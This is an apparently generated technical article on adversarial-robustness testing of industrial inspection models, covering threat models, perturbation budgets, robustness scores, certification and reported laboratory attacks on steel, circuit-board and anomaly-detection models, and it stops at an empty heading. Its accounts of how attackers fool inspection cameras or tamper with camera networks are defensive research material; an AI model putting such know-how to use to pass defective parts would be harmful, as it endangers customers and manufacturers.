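# Continuous adversarial-robustness testing of industrial vision models and the choice of test fixtures

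## Inspection models, their errors and their possible attackers

Automated visual inspection uses cameras and software, often including a machine-learning model, to check manufactured parts for defects. An inspection model either assigns images of a part to classes, such as "scratched" or "bent", or scores how far they depart from normal, and the factory uses the result to accept or reject the part. The model can accept a defective part, which is called an escape, or reject a sound one, which is called a false reject. Small deliberate changes to an image, or to the part in front of the camera, can cause both errors, and adversarial-robustness testing measures how easily. A factory has to repeat these tests because results for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

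### From the camera to the reject arm

*Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a Bosch production line in India that inspects fuel injector needles in the usual stages. A motor turns each needle under an LED bar light, and every 20 degrees one camera photographs the shaft and another photographs the seat, the end that has to seal. Eighteen stops give 36 images per needle. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that sequences the machine's movements, synchronizes the cameras. Preprocessing shrinks each shaft image to 224 × 224 pixels and rescales its brightness values. One neural network then classifies the shaft as straight or bent. A second network outlines individual defects on the seat.

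The system then applies rules to turn these outputs into a decision. A shaft fails if at least three of its 18 images are classified as bad. For seat defects, the system applies ten rules that the engineers took from existing quality standards, one of which discards any detection no larger than 8 × 8 pixels. The engineers tested the system on 380 needles not used in training. When any single detection was enough for rejection, the system caught all 104 bad needles but also rejected 159 of the 276 good ones (57.6%). With the rules, the same networks still caught all 104 bad needles and rejected only 30 good ones (10.9%).

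The three-image rule also affects how many images an attacker must change. If all 18 shaft images show a bend, an attacker who wants the needle accepted must change the result on at least 16 of them. Getting a good needle rejected requires changing only three. A test that attacks single images and counts the errors would miss this difference.

Anomaly detectors need a threshold on their score. *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for strips of five plastic medicine vials, at a station of the kind that usually stands between filling and packaging. Its network, trained only on good vials, reconstructs each patch of the image but does so poorly where something unusual appears. The anomaly score is the difference between the patch and its reconstruction. Each of the four regions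 of a vial has its own threshold, and the system rejects the whole strip if any patch scores above the threshold for its region. The designers accept more false rejects in exchange for fewer escapes.

The decision then has to reach the machinery. *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (2025) describes a layout in which cameras send images to a PC over an Ethernet cable and PLCs control the moving parts. On many lines, the machinery includes an arm or gate that removes rejects. A rejected component may be inspected again. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) reports that at Siemens, circuit boards that fail the optical check go to a manual station, where operators find many of them sound.

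### A steel-surface classifier

Bosch keeps its images private, so a public data set is better for worked examples. The NEU surface-defect data, which Song and colleagues published in 2013, consist of 1,800 greyscale images of hot-rolled steel, each 200 × 200 pixels, according to *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023). There are 300 images of each of six defects: crazing (a web of fine cracks), inclusions (foreign matter in the steel), patches, pitted surface, rolled-in scale (oxide that the rollers press into the metal) and scratches. Lighting varies from image to image, and crazing looks much like rolled-in scale, as *One-Shot Recognition of Manufacturing Defects in Steel Surfaces* (2020) points out.

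Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026), in *RobustDefect-LLM*, trained four networks on these data. The best classified 268 of 270 held-out images correctly, or 99.26%. They then attached an action to each class. Scratches count as minor, and the system accepts them. Crazing, inclusions and pitting go to rework, and patches and rolled-in scale lead to rejection. An image goes to a person instead if the model's confidence in its top class is below 0.90, or if its top two classes lie less than 0.10 apart. (The second condition can never act alone. If one class has at least 0.90, no other can have more than 0.10, so the gap is at least 0.80.)

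The NEU data contain no images of defect-free steel, so "accept" here means classifying a surface as scratched, which is treated as tolerable. An escape is a surface with a worse defect, such as patches, that the model classifies as scratches with confidence of 0.90 or more. A false reject is a scratched surface that the model confidently classifies as patches.

The model made two mistakes on the held-out images, and neither would have been an escape. It classified an inclusion as pitting, both of which lead to rework, and a scratch as an inclusion, which would have meant needless rework. Both predictions had confidence below 0.60 and went to a person for review, as did most of the correct ones. Only 33 of the 270 images received an automatic decision, all of them correct. The other 88% went to review, far more than a busy line could handle. This is a laboratory prototype, and nobody has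 shown that its figures would hold in a steel mill.

### What the two errors cost

An escape usually costs more than a false reject. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) explains that a carpet fault caught at the loom costs less than one caught after gluing, because less work has gone into the material. An escaped fault moves on to the next stage or the customer. Pfab and Rothering studied a second model that clears some of the flagged circuit boards before an operator sees them. If the model fails to clear a sound board, an operator checks it, as would have happened without the model, but if it clears a defective board, the fault moves down the line. Their targets, which they call realistic for the shop floor, reflect this difference. At most 1% of defective boards may slip through, while the number of sound boards at the manual station should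 fall by at least 40%.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), by Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel, also uses a measure that gives priority to catching bad parts. It sets the threshold so that the model misses 2% of bad parts, then counts the good parts the model passes. The choice of measure greatly affects how well a model appears to perform. On one set of real-world defects, the widely used detector PatchCore scored 88.0 out of 100 on the standard measure of how well a model ranks bad parts above good ones, but at the 2% setting it passed only 16.5% of the good parts.

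*Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), on the inspection of power lines by drone, weighs missed defects against false alarms by setting the cost of a false alarm at 1 and the relative cost of a missed defect at ρ. In an invented batch of 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective, threshold A gives 1 missed defect and 198 false alarms, and threshold B gives 3 missed defects and 99 false alarms. B is more accurate because it makes about half as many errors. But A costs ρ + 198 and B costs 3ρ + 99, so A costs less when ρ is above 49.5. At ρ = 100, A costs 298 and B costs 399. A plant that has never estimated ρ has little basis for choosing between the thresholds, or for judging how serious a failed robustness test is.

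### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describe the making of one as an optimisation problem from the attacker's side. In symbols, the attacker looks for

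max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(y, f(x′))

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered image, y the correct class and f the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from y. ‖x′ − x‖ₚ measures the size of the change in a chosen norm p, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the test allows. The attacker looks for the image within the budget that has the highest loss. That image is an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it. If the model correctly classifies every image within the budget, it is robust to all permitted changes to x. Practical attacks may miss the worst case, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of vulnerability.

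Adversarial training, a common defence, uses the same maximum. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) recounts that Madry and colleagues framed it in 2018 as a min–max problem, in which an inner step finds the change to the input that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the model to lower that loss.

A common budget for changes to an image is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. Greyscale cameras usually record brightness in whole steps from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so under this budget a pixel of value 120 can take any value from 112 to 128, a change of about 3% of the full range in either direction. A pixel of value 3 can take values only from 0 to 11, because brightness cannot fall below 0. All 40,000 pixels of an NEU image can change by up to 8 steps at once.

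A perturbation budget ε is hard to interpret without its norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With ε = 8/255 in ℓ2, one pixel could change by 8 intensity steps if every other pixel stayed the same. Spread evenly over the image, the same budget allows a change of only 0.04 of a step per pixel, which rounding would erase.

Testers can also make mistakes with preprocessing. The steel classifier divides pixel values by roughly 0.225 before they enter the network. A tester who applied the 8/255 limit after that division would allow changes of fewer than 2 grey steps and overstate the model's robustness. The classifier also copies each grey image into three colour channels. An attack that alters the channels separately produces a coloured image, which a greyscale camera cannot produce.

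### Corruption, accuracy and robustness

Blur, glare, dust and sensor noise also change images, but nobody chooses them to defeat a particular model. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya tested their classifier on images damaged by random mixtures of blur, brightness change and noise. Accuracy fell from 99.26% to 87.78% at the mildest setting, then to 38.52% and 33.70% at the stronger ones. Even at the mildest setting, the noise typically changed a pixel by about 15 grey levels, nearly twice what ε = 8/255 allows. An attacker held to that limit can change each pixel less, but chooses the direction of every change to raise the loss. A corruption test therefore estimates a model's average performance under a certain kind of damage, not the worst case within a limit that an adversarial test looks for.

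Corruption and adversarial examples differ in how the change to the image came about, which the image alone may not reveal. An oily smear that lands on a part by accident is corruption, but if someone puts the same smear there to hide a crack, the image is an adversarial example. Dust that builds up on a lens over weeks is one cause of drift, a change over time in the images a model receives.

Accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget, and it can be much lower. In *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small network for handwritten digits scored 98.63% on unaltered images. Under a 20-step attack, its robust accuracy was 97.58% at ε = 0.02 (about 5 grey levels) and 32.47% at ε = 0.15 (about 38). Digits are much simpler than steel, so these results are little guide to the size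 of the gap in a factory.

To cause an escape under the steel classifier's rule, an attacker also has to make the model confident in the wrong class. In the same experiments, a simpler attack at ε = 0.15 turned one digit into a "1" with confidence 0.71. The rule would send a result like that to a person.

### What attackers know and what they can touch

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the results. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box assumptions are strong, and testers adopt them to measure how a system performs in the worst case. They are more realistic for the steel classifier than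 they sound, because its training images and network design are both public. An outsider could train a close copy, build attacks on it and try them on the original.

The other dimension is the attacker's access. The NIST taxonomy lists control of the training data, the model, the test data (the inputs to a finished model) and the source code, as well as query access, which means submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. Its sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can alter training images but not their labels. Four possible attackers on a factory differ mainly in their access.

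| Attacker | Likely aim | What they can touch | NIST capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier passing bad parts | Escapes | The surface of the part and how it arrives | Test data, through the part; slow query access |
| Insider | Escapes or false rejects | Lights, lens, thresholds, perhaps the model file | Test data, model, perhaps source code |
| Intruder on the plant network | Escapes, false rejects or a stoppage | Images in transit, camera settings | Test data, query access, perhaps the model |
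| Saboteur of training data | Escapes of a chosen defect, or a poor model | Images or labels for the next retraining | Training data, with or without labels |

The supplier is the most constrained attacker. Recent black-box methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but a supplier must submit a physical part for each query and may learn the result only when a shipment is returned weeks later. A supplier can also change the image only by grinding, polishing, oiling or marking the metal, not by setting pixel values, and the lighting may cancel the effect.

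There is evidence from real equipment for both the intruder and the insider. The industrial security company Nozomi Networks found nine vulnerabilities in a Cognex smart camera that factories use for part inspection. Someone on the same network segment could take over the camera, a user with few privileges could gain full control, and someone with limited access to the engineer's workstation could tamper with the jobs that the camera later runs. The US cybersecurity agency published an advisory, CISA's *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* (2025), and Cognex told customers to move to newer products, according to SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking*. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) demonstrated that an attacker on the network link of a car's camera can replace all or part of an image. These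 findings show what researchers could do, but they do not show that anyone has attacked a factory this way.

Adversarial testing is less useful against someone who fully controls the camera, because they can replace the image or raise the threshold instead of making a subtle 8-step change. Passwords, separate networks and access logs defend against this kind of attacker. Adversarial tests matter most against people who can influence the image but not the decision logic, above all the supplier, but also an intruder who wants the images to look normal to anyone who checks. Sabotage requires different tests, because the saboteur does the damage during training and may leave the images on the line untouched.

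### Fixtures and harnesses

In software testing, a fixture is the fixed set of data and settings that a test starts from, so that runs are comparable. Factories use the same word for a device that holds a part in place, such as the motor-driven "rotary fixture" that turns Bosch's needles. Software and production engineers can easily confuse the two meanings when they talk to each other.

A fixture for adversarial testing is a versioned test case with four components: unaltered, correctly labelled base images; a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources and what the attacker can change; an attack with all its settings; and a pass criterion. The pass criterion belongs in the fixture because "robust" has no meaning without a limit on failures. In software engineering, by contrast, engineers often keep the criterion outside the fixture.

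For the steel classifier, one fixture could use the 90 held-out images of patches and rolled-in scale, the two defects that call for rejection. Its threat model is an intruder who knows the model fully, can alter images on their way from the camera and wants bad steel accepted. The attack alters each image in 20 steps to make the classifier label it "scratches", within ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. The fixture passes if the system accepts at most one of the 90 images. That limit is invented, and a real one should be based on the plant's cost ratio.

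The harness is the software and schedule that run the fixtures against a model and record the results. It has to reproduce the whole decision process, including the resizing, the 0.90 confidence rule and any vote across several images. Otherwise it will count errors that a person would have caught or, on a line like Bosch's, record a needle as an escape because one of 18 images changed class.

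## What a robustness score measures

When a harness attacks an inspection model, it records whether the model was right about each base image before the attack and again after it. Engineers can compute several scores from these records, and the scores sometimes differ on which of two models is more robust. Every score also depends on how thoroughly the attack searched and how many images the test used.

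### Scores for classifiers

Robust accuracy is a share of all base images, including those the model got wrong before any attack. The attack success rate is usually the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. With that definition, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate.

Another score is the smallest successful perturbation, the size d of the smallest change with which an attack caused an error on a given image. If the model misclassifies the unaltered image, d is 0. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use these distances to calculate robust accuracy at every budget at once:

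R(ε) = (number of images with d > ε) / (number of images)

Suppose an attack on two models finds the following distances for the same ten images, in grey steps under the ℓ∞ norm. (The numbers are invented, and ten images are far too few for a real comparison.)

- Model A: 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12
- Model B: 0, 0, 0, 5, 7, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20

| Score | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
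| Accuracy on unaltered images | 100% | 70% | A |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 8 steps | 60% | 50% | A |
| Attack success rate at ε = 8 steps | 40% | 29% (2 of 7) | B |
| Median smallest perturbation | 9 steps | 9.5 steps | B |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 10 steps | 20% | 50% | B |

Model B has the better attack success rate partly because the calculation excludes the three parts it misclassified without an attack. An inspection model should get no credit for such mistakes, so robust accuracy is the safer main figure to report. But Model A's lead in robust accuracy disappears when the attack budget increases by two grey steps.

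Scionis and colleagues found similar reversals among 30 published models for everyday photographs, all built to resist attack. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one model had a robust accuracy of 66.5% and another 44.1%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first scored 64.2% and the second 77.1%. Developers had trained the first model against ℓ∞ changes and the second against ℓ2 changes. A plant that picks the norm and budget after seeing the results can make either model look better.

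### Scores for anomaly detectors

Researchers usually judge anomaly detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

AUROC can fall far below 50% under attack. *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual attack, which raises the anomaly scores of normal images and lowers those of anomalous ones. On MVTec AD, a public set of product photographs with defects made in a laboratory, this attack at ε = 8/255 cut PatchCore's AUROC from 99.1% to 3.9%. The detector then gave almost every normal image a higher anomaly score than almost every defective one.

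An AUROC computed with both normal and defective parts under attack combines the effects of two attackers, one who wants good parts rejected and one who wants defective parts accepted. Suppose three normal parts score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, three defective ones score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the plant rejects anything above 0.45. If an attacker can shift every score by 0.2 in the harmful direction, AUROC falls from 100% to 22%. A supplier trying to pass bad parts would alter only the defective ones. AUROC would then be 78%, but two of the three defective parts would escape detection. For a detector with a fixed threshold, the escape rate and false-reject rate under attack are more useful than AUROC.

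Even without an attack, AUROC can favour the wrong detector. Baitieva and colleagues report that, on real-world defects, PatchCore passed only 16.5% of the good parts while missing 2% of the bad ones. A detector called MMR passed 27.6% of the good parts in the same comparison, although its AUROC was slightly lower.

The ranking can also depend on whether testers score whole images or individual pixels. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, compared their own defended detector with PatchGuard on VisA, another public inspection data set. Under attack, PatchGuard was better at identifying defective images (75.8% against 61.8%), but their detector was better at locating defective pixels (91.2% against 85.1%). The image score matters more for a station that rejects whole parts.

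### Why a tested score is only an upper bound

If an attack causes an error by changing an image by 9 steps, a smaller change that the attack missed might also cause one. The measured distance can be larger than the smallest change that causes an error, but never smaller, so the robust accuracy calculated from these distances can only be exact or too high for the tested images. A high score may mean that the model is robust or that the attack was weak.

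In Khan and Krawczyk's tests, the robustness score depended heavily on the attack. On MVTec AD, their defended detector had an AUROC of 97.7% without an attack. With the same budget of 8/255 for each attack, the AUROC fell to 78.2% under a one-step attack, 76.2% under a 20-step attack and 67.1% under an adaptive attack, which takes account of the defence. On VisA, however, the 20-step attack was slightly stronger than the adaptive one, reducing the AUROC to 61.8% compared with 62.5%. Testers should run several attacks and keep the worst result for each image.

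Published scores have often been too high for this reason. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack in 2020 and found lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. According to NIST's taxonomy, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks.

Searching longer for adversarial examples can only lower the score. One of the models that Scionis and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 20.3% under AutoAttack in ℓ2. Their own combination of attacks lowered this to 16.8% with 4,000 passes through the model per image, 15.7% with 8,000 and 15.5% with 12,000. The small final drop suggests that running these attacks longer would lower the score little further. But they all follow the model's gradients, the slopes that show which pixel changes raise the loss,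 so a defence that hides the gradients could still look stronger than it is.

Showing that a model fails a fixture therefore takes less work than showing that it passes. Suppose the pass criterion is 60% robust accuracy. If a quick attack brings the model down to 55%, it has failed, because further attacks cannot raise its score. If the quick attack leaves it at 65%, the tester has to search harder before trusting the result.

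### Proofs of robustness

Certification replaces the search with a mathematical guarantee. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of images that a model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying correctly under any perturbation within a given radius. This share is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy. If a model has a certified robust accuracy of 40% and an attack with the same norm and radius reduces its accuracy on the same images to 59%, its true robust accuracy on those images is between 40% and 59%.

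Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Because p cannot be calculated exactly, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical lower bound for it, which makes the guarantee very likely rather than certain.

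On a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), noise with σ = 0.25 gives a radius of about 0.62 at 99.9% confidence if the model assigns the same label to all 1,000 noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, the radius is still only 0.95. On a 200 × 200 steel image, that radius covers a uniform change of 1.2 grey steps. Covering 8 steps on every pixel would require a radius of 6.3, and therefore noise with σ of about 1.65, which would hide any defect.

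Smoothing is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 photographs with up to 100,000 noisy copies each took over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. At that rate, 2,000 base images would take 60 GPU-hours. The guarantee applies only to the classifier that votes over noisy copies, so the plant would also have to run the vote on the line. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calls the sampling prohibitive for small devices with little parallel computing power. It adds that smoothing usually requires retraining on noisy images, which lowers the model's ordinary accuracy.

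Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition in which each tool receives a network, a property to check and a time limit. For an image classifier, the property might be that no change within ε alters the class of a given image. The tool proves the property, produces a counterexample, or runs out of time and leaves the question open. A set of 100 images could have at most 3.6 minutes per image. The organisers still describe neural-network verification as an open problem, and NIST names scale, the computation required and the limited range of supported operations as the main obstacles. The tools can also be wrong. Talluri reports that a benchmark by He and colleagues revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

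A newer approach builds the guarantee into the network by limiting how fast its output can change. If the output cannot change by more than K per unit of input change, and it lies a distance m from the decision boundary, no input change smaller than m/K can alter the class. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, but Hu and colleagues trained versions with one to two billion. Their guarantee covers only ℓ2 changes, however, and a plant would have to replace its existing model with one of this design. A proof about small pixel changes also doesn't cover a mark on the part or a moved lamp.

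### How many base images a test needs

A test on a sample of images has sampling error, even if the attack never misses. For a robust accuracy p measured on n independent images, the approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 2,000 images and p = 59%, the interval is ±2.2 points, or roughly 57% to 61%. It widens to ±6.8 points with 200 images and ±13.6 with 50. Halving the interval takes four times as many images. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar intervals for attack success rates on text models, ±12 to 14 points with 50 prompts and ±5.5 to 6.9 with 200.

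The formula assumes the images are independent, but photographs of the same part are not. On Bosch's injector line, 2,000 shaft images would come from only about 111 needles. If the attack tended to succeed or fail on all the images of a needle together, the interval would be closer to ±9 points. The interval also doesn't account for errors the attack failed to find, so the true figure could lie below its lower end.

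The formula doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because it gives an interval of zero width. Suppose a model withstands an attack on all 60 images of a rare defect. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − q)⁶⁰. That chance falls to 5% when q is 4.9%, so the model could still fail on about one image in 20. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

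A low failure rate is hard to demonstrate when defects are rare. To show that an attack gets no more than 1% of defective parts through, matching the limit on missed boards at Siemens, a plant would need about 300 independent images of defective parts and no failures. A model with a true failure rate of about 5% could pass the steel fixture, which allows one accepted defective part among 90 images.

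### What an average hides

Suppose those 60 rare-defect images belong to a set of 2,000, and the model resists the attack on 1,180 of the other 1,940. Its overall robust accuracy is 59% if the attack succeeds on all 60 and 62% if the model resists on all 60, so complete failure on that defect lowers the overall score by only 3 points.

Scores can differ widely between classes in laboratory tests. *RODEO* (2025), a method for detecting unfamiliar images, reached an average AUROC of 69.3% under AutoAttack on ten classes of small everyday photographs. The class scores ranged from 53.6%, little better than guessing, to 80.0%.

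A plant should report a separate score and confidence interval for each defect class. With 45 images per class, as in the held-out steel data, the interval around a score of 59% is about ±14 points, so the class that scores lowest in a single run may rank there by chance.

Averages also give escapes and false rejects equal weight, even though escapes cost more. Suppose again that an escape costs 100 times as much as a false reject, and take a fixture with 100 defective and 100 sound parts. Under attack, model C lets 10 defective parts escape and rejects 40 sound ones, while model D lets 20 escape and rejects 10. D has the higher robust accuracy, 85% against 75%, but its errors cost as much as 2,010 false rejects, compared with 1,040 for C.

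The right weighting also depends on the attacker. If an intruder alters every image in a batch of 10,000 parts, 100 of them defective, C would produce 10 escapes and 3,960 false rejects, at a cost of 4,960. D would produce 20 escapes and 990 false rejects, at a cost of 2,990, so D is now the better choice. If a supplier alters only the defective parts, C is better because it lets half as many through. The mix of parts in the cost calculation should therefore come from the threat model, not from the test set's proportions.

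### Can attack results be compared with safety standards?

Safety standards limit how often equipment may fail, and it is tempting to compare a robustness score with those limits. Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023), in *Safety-critical computer vision*, a survey in the journal *Artificial Intelligence Review*, propose doing so. They argue that dust, lens flare or a failing sensor could by accident produce the same effect as an attack. The failure rate under attack would then be an upper bound on the failure rate in bad but ordinary conditions. They calculate it as

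failure rate = wrong classifications / total time taken to classify the images, in seconds

Adversarial testing is attractive because it needs far fewer images. By their account, the standards would require between 10⁷ and 10¹² ordinary test images, whereas they attacked only 100 images per model. The resulting rates were roughly 0.1 failures per second for handwritten digits and 100 per second for small photographs. The strictest level in their table requires fewer than 10⁻¹² failures per second for continuously operating equipment. They conclude that none of the models they tested is close to safe enough.

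The comparison does not hold, mainly because an attack searches for failures rather than sampling what the camera sees. If only one in a trillion possible noise patterns made the model accept a cracked part, a good attack would find one and the test would count a failure, even though random sensor noise might never produce such a pattern in the life of the factory. The survey acknowledges that not every disturbance raises the loss, but still places the true error between the ordinary test error and the failure rate under attack.

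Even that upper bound is unreliable, because real disturbances can be larger than the attack's budget. The mildest noise in Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's tests went well beyond 8 grey steps, and an attack limited to 8 cannot establish with certainty how a model handles such images. Meyers and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks may not be the best possible and so may underestimate the failure rate. They take this as strengthening their conclusion, but it also means the measured rate is not a true upper bound.

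Measuring failures per second also makes the score depend on the computer's speed, so a plant could improve its score by buying a slower computer. If a model makes 40 errors on 100 attacked images in half a second, its rate is 80 failures per second. On a computer ten times faster, the same 40 errors give 800 per second, although the factory still makes parts at the same speed. The survey notes that faster hardware raises the rate, but attributes the increase to the model. It also found that the small improvements from defences came largely from slower computation, not from fewer errors.

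A test on 100 images also could not show that a model meets such a standard. Even if the model resisted every attack, its failure rate per attacked image could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. The results do show that these laboratory models are easy to attack, and the error counts can help compare models tested under identical conditions.

A robustness test estimates only the share of attacked defective parts that pass inspection, for an attacker with the stated knowledge and budget. To estimate daily escapes in the field, a plant could multiply that share by the number of defective parts attacked each day, then add its ordinary daily escapes. The plant needs evidence about attackers to estimate the number of attacked parts.

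## How vulnerable inspection models are, and whether anyone attacks them

Researchers have fooled inspection models many times in the laboratory, but there is much less evidence that anyone is fooling the ones in factories. Most of the laboratory work assumes an attacker who can set the value of every pixel, which a supplier cannot do.

### Anomaly detectors

The most thorough tests concern anomaly detectors. Nafez and colleagues attacked seven standard detectors with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps. They used 1,000 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their data sets included MVTec AD (15 kinds of product or material), VisA (12 kinds) and MPDD (six kinds of metal part). On MVTec AD, the detectors' AUROCs were 98.0% to 99.9% on unaltered images and 0.0% to 13.7% under attack. No detector scored above 14.5% under attack on any of the three data sets.

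Training the older detectors on attacked images helped little. Nafez and colleagues tried it with six of them, and the best reached 26.7% on MVTec AD under attack. They attribute this to the fact that many detectors are trained only on good parts, so they never learn to resist an attack on a defective one. Their own detector, PatchGuard, distorts small regions of good parts to create artificial defects, then trains on attacked versions of both. It reached 71.1% under attack, but only 88.1% on unaltered images, compared with 99.1% for PatchCore. In everyday use, when nobody is attacking, PatchGuard would therefore rank a defective part below a good one about 13 times as often as PatchCore.

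Khan and Krawczyk studied detectors that need only a few reference images. Their detector compares each patch of a new image with patches from images of good parts, four in the main experiments. It uses a general-purpose vision network called DINOv2, which they did not retrain. The closest reference patch can switch as the image changes, which makes the gradients too erratic for an attack to follow. They therefore trained a small network on 50 more images of good parts to imitate the patch scores, and ran a 20-step PGD attack on that network. The resulting images also fooled the real detector.

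The table gives AUROCs before and after attack, all at 8/255.

| Detector | Tested by | Attack | MVTec AD | VisA | MPDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | Nafez and colleagues | PGD, 1,000 steps | 99.1 → 3.9 | 95.1 → 1.7 | 91.3 → 6.8 |
| PatchGuard | Nafez and colleagues | PGD, 1,000 steps | 88.1 → 71.1 | 88.5 → 74.3 | 85.4 → 68.6 |
| PatchGuard | Khan and Krawczyk | PGD, 20 steps | 92.7 → 68.3 | 90.8 → 75.8 | 85.8 → 70.6 |
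| Four-image detector, undefended | Khan and Krawczyk | PGD, 20 steps | 97.5 → 25.8 | 91.2 → 24.9 | 78.7 → 32.1 |
| Four-image detector, defended | Khan and Krawczyk | PGD, 20 steps | 97.7 → 76.2 | 89.5 → 61.8 | 76.3 → 59.4 |
| Four-image detector, defended | Khan and Krawczyk | Adaptive | 97.7 → 67.1 | 89.5 → 62.5 | 76.3 → 55.4 |

The two sets of results for PatchGuard don't quite agree. An attack with 20 steps should be weaker than one with 1,000 and leave a higher score, as it did on VisA and MPDD. On MVTec AD it left a lower one, and the score without an attack also differed, by 4.6 points. Something other than the number of steps must have changed, perhaps the training run. (Nafez and colleagues also published 92.7% as PatchGuard's score for locating defective pixels in unaltered MVTec AD images, which may be a coincidence.)

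On MVTec AD, the defended four-image detector scores 76.2% under the 20-step attack, compared with 68.3% for PatchGuard, but it loses this lead under stronger attacks. It falls to 67.1% under the adaptive attack, while PatchGuard scored 69.2% under the strongest attack that Nafez and colleagues tried on it. On unaltered images, the four-image detector is much better than PatchGuard on MVTec AD but much worse on MPDD. A plant choosing between the two would learn more by testing both on its own parts than by reading either paper.

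### Steel surfaces and circuit boards

Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya describe their steel classifier as "robustness-aware", but they tested it only with random damage, so their results do not measure robust accuracy. They applied blur, a brightness change and noise independently, each with a probability of 70%, so about 3% of the images received no damage.

Their figures hint at the kind of errors to expect. At the middle setting, accuracy was 38.5%, but precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, averaged 73.5% over the six classes. This can happen when a model assigns most damaged images to one or two classes and rarely predicts the others. The averages don't show which classes the model might have favoured. Favouring rolled-in scale would mostly cause false rejects, while favouring scratches, which the system accepts, could cause some escapes.

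In *SHIELD-PCB*, Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2024) attacked a small network that sorts circuit-board components into 20 classes, such as capacitors and resistors. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel once in the direction that raises the loss. They then trained the network on attacked images and added a filter to discard suspicious-looking ones. The defended network classified most components correctly, but this result covers only the images that the filter let through.

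That procedure can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose the filter discards 30 of 100 attacked images and the network classifies 63 of the other 70 correctly. Its accuracy on the filtered images is 90%, but the system has classified only 63 of the original 100 correctly. On a production line, somebody would have to inspect the 30 discarded components. The network also recognises types of component rather than defects, so mistaking a resistor for a capacitor would cause an escape only if a later step compared the result with the board's parts list. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks could still succeed.

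Attacks on chip designs came earlier. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019) describes attacks on a network that searches chip layouts for hotspots, patterns that are likely to print badly on silicon. The researchers altered layouts to hide the hotspots and reported a high success rate, both when they had full access to the network and when they could only query it. An attacker has more control here than in the inspection of finished parts, because the network reads the design file exactly as altered, whereas inspection starts with a photograph.

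### Detectors that draw boxes

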